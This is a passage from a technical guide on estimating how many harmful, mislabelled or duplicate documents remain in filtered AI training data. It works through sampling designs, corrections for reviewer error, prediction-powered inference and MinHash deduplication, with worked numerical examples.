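| 3 | 76,700 | 93% |

Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* objects to tests in legal document review that fail a search if the sample contains any relevant documents. If the minimum acceptable recall is 70%, a search needs about 94% recall before it is more likely to pass than fail. The result can also depend on how a reviewer judges a single borderline document.

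Drawing a new sample after each failed test raises the chance of eventually passing an unacceptable corpus. If that chance is 5% for each test, it rises to nearly 10% over two attempts and 23% over five. Dimm limits this risk by planning the extra stages in advance. To test for a recall of about 75%, reviewers sample the whole collection until they have 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it found at least 24 of these and reject it if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50, 100, 200 and if necessary 400 relevant documents, with new limits at each stage. Dimm chose the limits so that the whole procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a search with recall below 70%.

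This saves a lot of reading when the answer is clear, but reviewers still have to find enough relevant documents. If 0.1% of the crawl is harmful, they have to read about 25,000 unfiltered documents to collect the first 25 harmful ones, and about 400,000 if the test goes to its last stage.

Changing the filter after looking at the sample causes a similar problem. Suppose reviewers find one harmful page among 10,000, and the developer adds a rule that removes it. The sample is now clean, but the developer cannot claim the bound of 297,000, because they wrote the rule to fit that sample. Similar pages with different wording may still be in the data. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require developers to finalize the filter before anyone looks at the audit labels, and to draw a new sample if the old one leads them to change the filter.

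Using a running estimate to decide when to stop can introduce bias. Many legal reviews stop as soon as the estimated recall reaches its target, which tends to be too early. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show this with an example in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. The reviewers have secretly marked a random sample of 10 documents, and they stop when they have found five of them. On average, they will have read only 5/11 of the collection, or about 45%. The paper gives a rule that corrects for this and can also attach a confidence level to the recall.

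Reviewers can sometimes safely stop before they have found nearly every relevant document. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes stopping rules based on how confident medical reviewers are in the answer to their question. These rules give results comparable to those of rules based on recall, but reviewers examine far fewer documents. Missing a study may not matter if it would only have confirmed the answer, but a harmful document that reviewers miss still goes into training.

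### Sampling by tokens

A random sample of documents is as likely to include a short note as a long manual, and a page that appears once in training as one that appears seven times. Auditors have a similar problem with invoices, since an error in a large one usually matters more. One solution is *monetary-unit sampling*, in which the auditor treats the total as a row of dollars, picks dollars at random, and checks the invoice that each belongs to. An invoice for $50,000 is 100 times as likely to be checked as one for $500. If the auditor picks *n* dollars and all the invoices are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the share of the money in incorrect invoices.

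A developer can do the same by choosing random positions in the final stream of training tokens and having reviewers read the document at each position. If document *i* has *t*ᵢ tokens and appears *c*ᵢ times in training, its chance of selection on each draw is

*q*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (sum of *t*ⱼ*c*ⱼ over all kept documents)

When tokens are drawn at random, the share of draws that land in harmful documents estimates the share of training tokens in those documents. If 10,000 draws turn up nothing harmful, that share is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, or 1.5 billion tokens in a training run of 5 trillion. Auditors often count an invoice that is 20% too high as a fifth of an error. Reviewers could likewise count only the harmful part of a long document.

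When training repeats some documents, sampling by document and sampling by token can give very different results. Suppose the best 1% of documents appear seven times each, the maximum in Olmo 3, and the others appear once. If all documents are equally long, the top 1% supplies 6.6% of the training tokens. A sample of 10,000 distinct documents would include about 100 from this group, while 10,000 draws by token would include about 660.

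Pinterest uses a similar measure for posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of views that go to such posts, so each post counts in proportion to its views. Pinterest samples posts every day and has a language model label them. It also has a record of where each sampled post's views came from, so it can calculate separate figures for different countries or parts of the site from a single sample.

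Developers looking for poison should sample unique documents with equal probability rather than sample by token, because the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their length. Under token sampling, a poisoned document of 250 tokens is only a quarter as likely to be picked as an ordinary page of 1,000 tokens.

### Pages from the same website

The rule of three also assumes that each draw is independent. A developer might save effort by choosing 500 websites at random and reading 20 pages from each, which also makes 10,000 pages. But pages from one site tend to be alike. After 19 harmless recipes, a twentieth page from the same cooking site is probably another harmless recipe, so it adds little information.

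Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If reviewers read *m* pages from each site, and *ρ* is the correlation between pages on the same site, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of pages by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 20 pages per site and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 10,000 pages provide about as much information as 1,490 independent ones. A clean sample would then give an upper bound of roughly 2 million harmful documents, compared with 297,000 if all 10,000 pages were independent. Reviewers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean sample, because it contains no harmful pages to compare. The safest assumption is that all pages on a site are alike, which reduces the effective sample size to 500.

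The bound holds if the developer draws pages independently from the whole kept set, even if most of the harmful pages are on a few websites, because it makes no assumption about where those pages are. It may not hold if the developer reads one file of the crawl from beginning to end, because neighbouring documents may come from the same site or day.

Because harmful pages can cluster on the same site, finding one in the sample is a good reason to examine the rest of its site, just as Deal Genius's two emails justified another search. The developer can delete any other harmful pages found this way, but should leave all the extra pages out of the estimate because they were not part of the random sample.

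### Sampling guided by a classifier

Since random samples contain so few harmful documents, developers can use a classifier to decide where to look. Even after filtering, some kept documents score closer to the threshold than others, and a second classifier might rank them better. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the kept set into bands by score, draws a random sample from each band, and weights the results by the size of the band:

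residual count = sum over bands of *N*ₕ × *k*ₕ/*n*ₕ

Here *N*ₕ is the number of documents in a band, *n*ₕ is the number reviewers read, and *k*ₕ is the number they find harmful.

Suppose the top-scoring 1% of kept documents contains 15,000 of the 20,000 harmful ones. Reviewers read 20,000 documents from that 1% and 20,000 from the other 99%.

| | Top 1% by score | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the band | 9.9 million | 979 million |
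| Harmful documents (unknown to the developer) | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Documents read | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Likely number found | 30 | 0 |
| Estimate | 14,800 | 0 |
| 95% limits | 10,000 to 21,200 | at most 147,000 |

The estimate for the top band is good. In the other band, reviewers will find no harmful documents about 90% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 147,000 for that band. If they find one, it represents about 49,000 documents, and the total estimate rises from 14,800 to nearly 64,000.

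The usual margin of error can hide this because it estimates each band's uncertainty from the hits, so a band with no hits appears to have no uncertainty. In the example, the 95% interval is about 9,500 to 20,100, which barely includes the true number. If 50,000 harmful documents were hidden in the lower band, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that reviewers found none of them, and the developer would then publish much the same interval. Liu reports this problem at YouTube and warns that guided sampling makes it worse by taking fewer samples where violations are rare. Liu's team had better results with an interval calculated after adding a few imaginary hits and misses to each band.

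*Importance sampling* is a more flexible version that gives each document its own probability of selection. If document *i* has probability *q*ᵢ on each draw, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate after *n* draws is

residual count = (1/*n*) × sum of *y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ over the documents drawn

This is right on average, because a document that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts for a tenth as much. It works only if the developer knows the selection probabilities and every document that might be harmful has some chance of being drawn. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, contrasts such samples with the common practice of sending reviewers only the highest-scoring items. Low-scoring items then have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their exclusion.

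Liu derives the probabilities that give the most precise estimate. A document's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the harmful share among documents with the same score. In the example, harmful documents are about 297 times as common in the top band, so reviewers should sample it at about 17 times the rate of the other band. Because the lower band is so much larger, most of the reading still takes place there:

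| Plan for reading 40,000 documents | Read in the top 1% | Read in the other 99% | Standard error of the estimate | Upper bound for the other 99% if nothing is found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | 400 | 39,600 | 22,200 | 74,000 |
| Half in each band | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15,900 | 147,000 |
| Square-root rule | 5,900 | 34,100 | 13,000 | 86,000 |

Guidance makes the estimate more precise, but it does not lower the bound on what the classifier overlooks. For each document that reviewers read in the top band, they read one fewer in the lower band, so both guided plans have a higher bound there than the purely random plan.

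The square-root rule also requires the developer to know how common harmful documents are at each score. Liu notes that past samples often contain no violations at low scores. If the developer took this to mean that there are none, the rule would set the sampling rate there to zero, and nobody would discover the mistake. Harmful documents would also become more common at those scores if uploaders learned to evade the classifier. Liu therefore suggests *defensive* sampling, which reserves a fixed share of the draws, between 10% and 50%, for an unguided sample.

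Guided sampling has worked well at Pinterest. Dobi and colleagues make a post's chance of selection depend on both its views and its risk score, with a small minimum so that no post is excluded. They have run the system daily for more than a year, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each of the three policies they describe. For the same number of labels, using the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, say that labelling on this scale is too expensive for Pinterest to repeat for every experiment, so they use a cheaper substitute measure.

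Relying too heavily on the score can widen the confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules. Multiplying each post's views by its score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts carried very large weights. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels.

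Violations in that simulation were also about 250 times as common as harmful documents in the running example. Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential. A platform that wants to know whether violations rose last week can manage with a good estimate of the violations its classifier recognises, provided the number it misses does not change much. A developer who wants to show that almost nothing dangerous remains is more concerned with the harmful documents the classifier misses.

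Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that cleverer sampling can't avoid this. Their proof covers audits that use classifier scores or choose each document based on what reviewers have already found. Suppose an audit must have at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out *m* or more harmful documents, wherever they may be, and at least a 95% chance of ruling them out when there are none. Then, if the kept set of *N* documents is in fact clean, reviewers must read at least 0.9*N*/*m* of them on average. For 1,000 harmful documents in the running example, that is about 890,000. A simple random sample needs about 3 million, so no design could save more than about two thirds of the reading.

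To get a low bound from fewer documents, a developer has to assume something about where the harmful ones are, for instance that at most a quarter of them are outside the top-scoring 1%. In the example, this would reduce the upper bound for the whole kept set from well over 100,000 to about 28,000. Evidence for the assumption would have to come from somewhere else, such as a test with planted documents.

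## Mistakes by the people and models who label the sample

Reviewers who read a sample of the kept documents will sometimes label a harmless document harmful or miss a harmful one. When harmful documents are very rare, false alarms distort the estimate far more than misses do, because nearly every document in the sample is harmless and could be wrongly labelled harmful.

In the running example, about 20 in every million kept documents are harmful. Suppose the reviewers have a sensitivity, or recall, of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Few real reviewers are that accurate. In a million documents, they would correctly flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The audit's estimate would be about 1,018 harmful documents per million, roughly 50 times the true rate. Across the whole kept set, it would be about a million harmful documents instead of 20,000.

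Samples with no flagged documents also become very rare. Reviewers who never made mistakes would have an 82% chance of finding nothing harmful in 10,000 documents, but reviewers with these error rates would have about a 1 in 26,500 chance of flagging nothing.

### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests for rare diseases, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. Let *r* be the true rate, *s* the reviewers' sensitivity and *f* their false-positive rate. The flagged documents consist of the harmful ones that reviewers recognise and the harmless ones that they wrongly flag, so

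observed rate = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f* = *f* + *r*(*s* − *f*)

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, subtracting 1,000 per million from 1,018 and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct rate, 20 per million. But the calculation takes a small difference between two much larger numbers, so it works only if the false-positive rate is almost exactly right. The table applies the formula to the same audit with slightly different values of *f*.

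| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate per million | Harmful documents in the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 576 | 570,000 |
| 0.09% | 131 | 130,000 |
| 0.099% | 31 | 31,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 20,000 |
| 0.102% | below zero | impossible |

Sensitivity matters much less. If the developer assumed 70% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 20 to 26 per million.

To measure the false-positive rate, a developer can give the reviewers documents known to be harmless. If the reviewers wrongly flag 10 out of 10,000, the exact 95% interval for *f* runs from 0.048% to 0.184%. The corrected estimate could then be anything from zero to about 590,000 harmful documents, even if the observed rate had no sampling error. Reducing the margin of error to 20 per million would take about 12 million known harmless documents.

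Dobi and colleagues have this problem at Pinterest, where they spend most of their checking effort on documents that do not break the rules. They normally publish the uncorrected rate and apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether points from different peer reviews were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 test pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. A zero may therefore only mean that the assumed false-positive rate was too high. The formula also cannot produce a positive estimate when the reviewer flags nothing, whatever error rates are assumed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of automated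 transactions in which a language model reported no defects but people confirmed 23.

The correction also assumes that reviewers' error rates are the same on the kept set as on the documents used to measure them. A developer might measure those rates on the raw crawl, which contains many lurid but harmless pages that the filter later removes. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% on the crawl and 0.09% on the kept set, reviewers would flag 918 documents per million in the kept set, and subtracting the 1,000 false positives expected from the crawl rate would give a negative estimate. Sensitivity may also be lower on the kept set, since harmful documents that get past a filter are probably harder for people to recognise.

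*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much error rates can vary between sets of text. Fiedler had language models mark two other models' answers to the same biology questions. For one judge, *s* − *f*, the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, with apparent confidence.

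### Reviewing the flagged documents again

A second review removes most false alarms with little extra work. In a sample of a million documents, the reviewers flag about 1,018, and an expert can reread them all. If the expert makes no mistakes, 18 stay flagged, which is close to the true count of 20. A second reviewer who is no better than the first does almost as well if their mistakes are independent, leaving about 16 harmful documents and one harmless one flagged.

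The reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. If one reader mislabels a page, perhaps from a thriller with a convincing laboratory scene, another is likely to make the same mistake. If the second reviewer upholds a tenth of the false alarms, 100 harmless documents remain flagged and the estimate is about 116 per million. It helps to mix some unflagged documents in with the flagged ones and not to tell the second reviewer which are which.

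Majority votes are another option. In Dobi and colleagues' tests against labels set by policy experts, the majority of three trained reviewers had a higher F1 than a single reviewer, by 3.4 points for one policy and 2.7 for another. Single language models varied more, with recall for the first policy ranging from 14 points below the single human reviewer's to 4 points above it.

Rereading flagged documents can't recover the harmful ones that the first reviewer passed. This is verification bias again, with the reviewer in place of the filter. If the reviewers' sensitivity were 50%, they would find 10 harmful documents per million and miss another 10. A perfect second reviewer who reread only the flagged documents would confirm the first 10 and never see the rest. Misses also raise the upper bound from a clean sample from 3/*n* to about 3/(*ns*), where *s* is the reviewers' sensitivity. For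 a sample of 10,000 documents, the bound rises from 297,000 harmful documents to 330,000 at 90% sensitivity and to about 590,000 at 50%.

A developer can measure reviewers' sensitivity by adding known harmful documents to the sample they label. If reviewers recognise 180 out of 200, their sensitivity is 90%, with an exact interval from 85% to 94%. Dividing the 18 confirmed documents per million by these limits gives a range of 19 to 21 per million, before allowing for sampling error. As with documents planted to test a filter, the measured sensitivity will be too high if the planted documents are easier to recognise than the harmful ones already in the sample.

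### A language model as the second reviewer

The classifier audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows how much an estimate can change when a second model checks the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 975 documents that the classifier had labelled severe, confirming the label for 2.7% and rating 61% benign. It also reviewed 1,000 documents from the next two lower severity categories and moved only 3 up to severe.

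Applying these shares to the whole corpus reduces the estimated share of severe documents from 1.0% to about 0.04%. Claude also gave a lower rating to 85% of the documents in the mildest harmful category, so they no longer counted as harmful. Even if every document in the middle category and every severe document that Claude did not rate benign were truly harmful, only about 1.8% of the corpus would be both flagged and harmful, instead of 4.7%.

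The accuracy of these revised figures depends on Claude's ratings. The second reviewer was also a model, so the 2.7% measures how often two models agree. Claude may have been too lenient, and two language models may overlook the same kinds of harm.

The revised figures also leave out the 95.3% of documents below the harmful range, which the audit did not cover. If Claude were to rate one in 1,000 of those documents severe, the severe share of the corpus would be 0.13%, more than three times the estimate from the flagged documents. The classifier may still have been adequate for the researchers' purpose, which was to add short moral reflections to the flagged documents. A false alarm put an unnecessary reflection on a harmless page, which did little damage.

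### Wrong labels in classification data

Wrong language or topic tags are usually much more common than dangerous documents, so false alarms matter less. Suppose 3.4% of a corpus has the wrong tag, and the reviewers again have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They would flag 3.16% of documents, and only about 3% of those flags would be false alarms. With these error rates, an audit overstates true rates below about 1% and understates higher ones.

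Because wrong tags are fairly common, an automatic method can look for them by comparing each tag with a classifier's prediction. *Confident learning*, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, works as follows:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this until every document has predictions from a classifier that did not train on it.
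2. For each label, take all the documents that carry it and average the probability that the classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each document, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If the most probable of these is not the document's own label, count it as a likely error.
4. Put the counts in a table, with the given labels as rows and the likely true labels as columns. Scale each row to the number of documents that carry its label. The share of documents off the diagonal is the estimated rate of wrong labels.

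Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for Czech and 0.80 for Slovak. A page tagged Slovak that gets a probability of 0.93 for Czech counts as a likely error. A page with 0.60 for Czech and 0.40 for Slovak reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the initial count. Each label has its own threshold because classifiers are less confident about some labels than others.

Northcutt and colleagues also found labelling errors in the test sets that researchers use to compare models. Across ten popular datasets, including the image collection ImageNet and a set of Amazon reviews, an average of 3.4% of test labels were wrong. Correcting the errors changed the ranking of some models.

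The method's output can be hard to interpret when the classifier is weak. In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) applied it to three Russian datasets and compared it with Dataset Cartography. Dataset Cartography trains one classifier for several passes over the data and flags examples whose given label keeps getting a low probability.

| Dataset | Training examples | Classifier's F1 before filtering | Flagged by confident learning | Flagged by Dataset Cartography |
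|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum messages, by emotion | 49,123 | 0.94 | 3.75% | 9.28% |
| Sentences, by whether they are acceptable Russian | 8,524 | 0.66 | 18.38% | 14.48% |
| Sentence pairs, by whether one implies the other | 2,337 | 0.64 | 35.47% | 10.95% |

Shevchenko and Bruches take the 35.47% as a sign of very noisy labels, though they accept that some flags may be mistaken. A simpler explanation for much of it could be the classifier's own errors. A classifier with an F1 of 0.64 on a task with two possible answers is probably wrong about a third of the time, so it would disagree with about a third of the labels even if every label were correct. The other method flagged less than a third as many examples in the same dataset.

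There is some evidence that the flags are meaningful. Removing the 829 flagged sentence pairs raised F1 from 0.644 to 0.658, while removing 829 random pairs lowered it to 0.523. The flagged pairs were evidently less useful for training, but they could have been correctly labelled and unusually difficult. The improvement is also small, roughly four more correct answers on a test set of about 290 pairs, and each experiment was run only once. Nobody checked the flagged pairs by hand. Until someone reads a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged pairs, it is better to treat the flagged 35.47% as pairs to check than to use that figure as an error rate.

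### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A language model can label a million documents for much less than people would charge, but its mistakes bias the result. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate that bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

estimate = (average model label over *N* documents) − (average of model label minus human label over *n* documents)

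Each label is 1 for a bad document and 0 for a good one. If *N* is large, the margin of error depends mainly on how much the differences between model and human labels vary, so a more accurate model gives a narrower interval.

Suppose a model checks the language tags of a million documents and marks 4.4% as wrong. People check 2,000 other documents, drawn at random from the same corpus, and find 70 wrong tags. The model marks 84 tags as wrong in the same 2,000 documents, but 20 of those are correct, and it misses 6 wrong ones. Its error rate is too high by 14 in 2,000, or 0.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 3.2% to 4.2%. The human labels alone give 3.5%, with an interval from 2.7% to 4.3%. Without the model, people would have to check about 5,200 documents to get an equally precise estimate.

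The method works whatever kind of mistakes the model makes, as long as the human labels meet two conditions. The human-labelled documents must be a random sample of the same collection, unless the developer uses weighting to correct for the difference, and they must play no part in building the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals are too narrow if the same data is used to train the model and to correct it. This could also happen if a developer rewrote the model's instructions until its answers matched the human labels, and then used those labels for the correction.

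For very rare documents, the basic estimator can be worse than using the human labels alone. Suppose people label 10,000 documents without mistakes, and the model has the error rates from the first example, 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. Nearly all the disagreements between the model and the people will be the model's false positives. There will be about 10 of these, and random variation in their number gives the estimate a standard error of about 320 per million. The human labels alone give a standard error of about 45 per million.

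*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight λ, chosen according to how informative the model is. Here the best weight is about 0.02, so the model contributes almost nothing. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the model reduces the number of human labels needed by about *R*², the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels explain. The reduction is about 69% for the language tags and under 2% for the harmful documents. A model with hardly any false alarms would do much better, but the developer would first have to show that its false alarms are that rare.

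Letting the model choose which documents people label can make the intervals unreliable. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several such methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the smallest share tested, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for both ordinary prediction-powered inference and purely random sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. The guided methods seldom picked those frauds, and an interval calculated without any of them could be both too low and too narrow. Fraud in this dataset was nearly 80 times as common as harmful documents in the running example.

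Researchers disagree about which correction is better for language-model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In their simulations, intervals based on a judge's raw labels almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

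The better estimator depends on how the human-labelled documents were selected. Chen and Lu's result assumes a random sample. For rare harms, developers will often collect extra harmful documents to have enough for measuring sensitivity, which makes such documents far more common in the labelled set than in the corpus. Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled set and the corpus, but the basic prediction-powered estimate becomes biased.

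Sometimes neither correction is worth making. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For every judge, using the human labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, even a fairly small model was accurate enough for the correction to help. They also found that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%, far above 20 in a million.

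### When experts disagree

All these corrections assume that each document has a correct label. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. But experts may read the same page carefully and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

Suppose the kept set contains 20,000 documents that every expert considers harmful and another 200,000 borderline ones, each of which any given expert has a 30% chance of calling harmful. The count then depends on how many experts have to agree:

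| A document counts as harmful if | Harmful documents in the kept set |
|---|---|
| All three reviewers say so | 25,400 |
| At least two of three say so | 63,200 |
| A single reviewer says so | 80,000 |
| Any of three reviewers says so | 151,400 |

The largest count is six times the smallest, even though no reviewer made a mistake and the table has no sampling error. Reading more documents would make each count more precise but would not help the developer choose between them.

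At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues find that most of their model's false alarms are borderline posts, and few are plainly harmless. They still count the borderline posts as errors because they define violations by the written policy. When widely seen posts keep turning up as violations, experts work out whether the policy is unclear, a new kind of threat has appeared or the model is wrong. If the policy is unclear, they rewrite it.

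Developers could do the same with disagreements about training data, but they need to know what the experts disagree about. If two biologists disagree about whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, at least one of them is mistaken, and a specialist in the technique may be able to settle the matter. More expertise won't help if they agree that the instructions work but disagree about whether a method already in textbooks should count as dangerous, so the developer has to adopt a rule. Publishing the rule and each reviewer's vote would let readers recalculate the count under a stricter or looser one.

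## Matching the corpus against lists of known items

Some filters look only for copies of items on an existing list, which avoids arguments about what counts as harmful. For example, child-protection organisations share lists of *hashes*, short codes computed from files, for known images of child sexual abuse, and developers of image datasets delete any file whose hash is on the list. Publishers and authors send opt-out and takedown lists of works they do not want in training data. Removing near-duplicates is a similar task, except that the corpus is compared with itself. Developers also search for questions from *benchmarks*, the standard tests they will later use to score the model, because a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score.

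All of these are forms of *record linkage*, which means deciding which records in two collections refer to the same item. Statistical offices have long used it to find the same person in, for example, tax records and a census. Some of their methods for estimating missed matches also work for training data.

Matching can only find items that are on the list. If a list covers 60% of the illegal images in a crawl, and matching catches 90% of those, the filter removes 54% of the illegal images. Record linkage helps to estimate the share of listed images that matching catches, but estimating how much the list covers takes other evidence, such as an independent search for illegal images.

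Copies also differ from their originals. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it misses a resized image. A perceptual hash changes only slightly, but the developer has to decide how large a difference still counts as a match. An opt-out list of web addresses misses copies of a listed article on other sites.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the standard theory of such decisions. It compares two records field by field. For each field, *m* is the probability that the records agree if they are a true match, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they are not. Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's weight, and disagreement adds log₂[(1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)], which is normally negative. The developer links pairs whose weight is above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower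 one, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Suppose a publisher sends a takedown list of 1,000 articles, and each has exactly one copy in an archive of a million web pages, making a billion possible pairs. Copies keep the title 90% of the time, the author's name 80% and the date 70%. Unrelated pages share a title once in 100,000 pairs, and an author or a date once in 1,000. With thresholds of 20 and 10, the results are as follows.

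| Fields that agree | Weight | True matches | Non-matching pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 35.6 | 504 | 0 | Link |
| Title and author | 24.4 | 216 | 10 | Link |
| Title and date | 23.6 | 126 | 10 | Link |
| Author and date | 15.8 | 56 | 1,000 | Review |
| Title only | 12.4 | 54 | 10,000 | Review |
| Author only | 4.6 | 24 | 1 million | Reject |
| Date only | 3.8 | 14 | 1 million | Reject |
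| None | −7.4 | 6 | 998 million | Reject |

In the table, the rule rejects 44 of the 1,000 true matches, an error rate of 4.4%, and links 20 of the billion non-matching pairs, an error rate of 2 in 100 million. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs for people to review. Even so, reviewers in this example must read about 11,000 pairs to find 110 copies.

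Even a very low false-link rate produces many false links when the rule is applied to a large number of pairs. If the developer matched the same list against the 989 million documents in the running example, the rule would make about 20,000 false links and send 11 million pairs to reviewers. Filters for web corpora therefore usually compare long stretches of text, which rarely match by chance.

Choosing the thresholds is partly a matter of judgement, as Kamat and Gutman (2024) point out in *Analysis of Linked Files*. Developers can also give the middle group to a language model. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to compare training tasks with benchmark problems and label each pair clean, contaminated or uncertain.

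Two records that share a rare surname are more likely to be a match than two that share a common one, so Fellegi and Sunter give rare names a higher weight. Ettinger and colleagues similarly gave more weight to rare *n-grams* (sequences of *n* words or tokens) when they searched Olmo 3's training data for benchmark questions.

### Estimating the error rates without labels

A developer can estimate *m* and *u* without labelling any pairs. With three fields, Fellegi and Sunter count how often pairs agree on each field, on each combination of two fields, and on all three. This gives seven counts for seven unknowns, which are the three values of *m*, the three values of *u* and the number of true matches.

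Statisticians now usually use the *expectation-maximisation* algorithm. It starts with guesses for the unknowns and uses them to calculate the probability that each pair is a match. It then re-estimates the unknowns from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Both methods usually assume that the fields are independent within each group. Among non-matching pairs, for example, a shared title should not make a shared author more likely. But a newspaper's weekly recipe column may have the same title and author every time. Suppose such columns account for half of the 10,000 non-matching pairs that share a title. About 5,000 non-matching pairs would then agree on both title and author, instead of the 10 expected under independence. The rule would link all of them, and false links would outnumber true ones by nearly six to one.

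The estimates of *m* and *u* would be wrong too. Under the independence assumption, fields should agree together unusually often only in true matches, so the algorithm would probably count many of the columns as copies. Fellegi and Sunter warned that dependence could seriously affect the estimated probabilities, though they thought it would have little effect on the choice of links if the records contained enough information. *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020) reports that Belin and Rubin concluded in 1995 that the method fails to capture actual error rates because the assumption usually does not hold. The method may therefore be good enough for choosing which documents to delete but still give a poor estimate of how many copies remain.

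### Misses due to blocking

Large corpora contain too many pairs of documents to compare every one. After deleting exact copies, Ettinger and colleagues still had 12.8 billion documents, which form about 82 billion billion pairs. Developers therefore use blocking to choose which pairs to compare, and treat the rest as non-matches.

A mistake at this stage can't be corrected later. Sadinle and Fienberg (2012), in *A Generalized Fellegi–Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage*, linked homicide records from three Colombian agencies. In one example, they compared only records from the same town. If two agencies recorded different towns for the same killing, that method could not link the records, however well the other details agreed.

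Developers commonly use *MinHash* to find near-duplicates. The software splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of different sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. A hash function turns each sequence into a number, and the software keeps the smallest number from each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of the different sequences, and both documents have it only if they share that sequence. Their smallest numbers therefore match with probability *s*.

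The software repeats this with many hash functions and groups the results into bands. A widely used setting has 14 bands of 8 hashes, and the software compares two documents only if they agree on all 8 hashes in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability *s*⁸, so

probability of comparison = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity | Pairs compared | Pairs never compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
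| 0.6 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

A few edits can move a copy into the range where misses are common. If someone changes 30 widely spaced words in a 1,000-word page, each change affects five sequences, so 150 of the 996 sequences change. The similarity to the original falls to 0.74, and the software has a 27% chance of never comparing the two pages. Doubling the number of bands to 28 would reduce that chance to about 8%, but the software would compute twice as many hashes and compare more unrelated pages.

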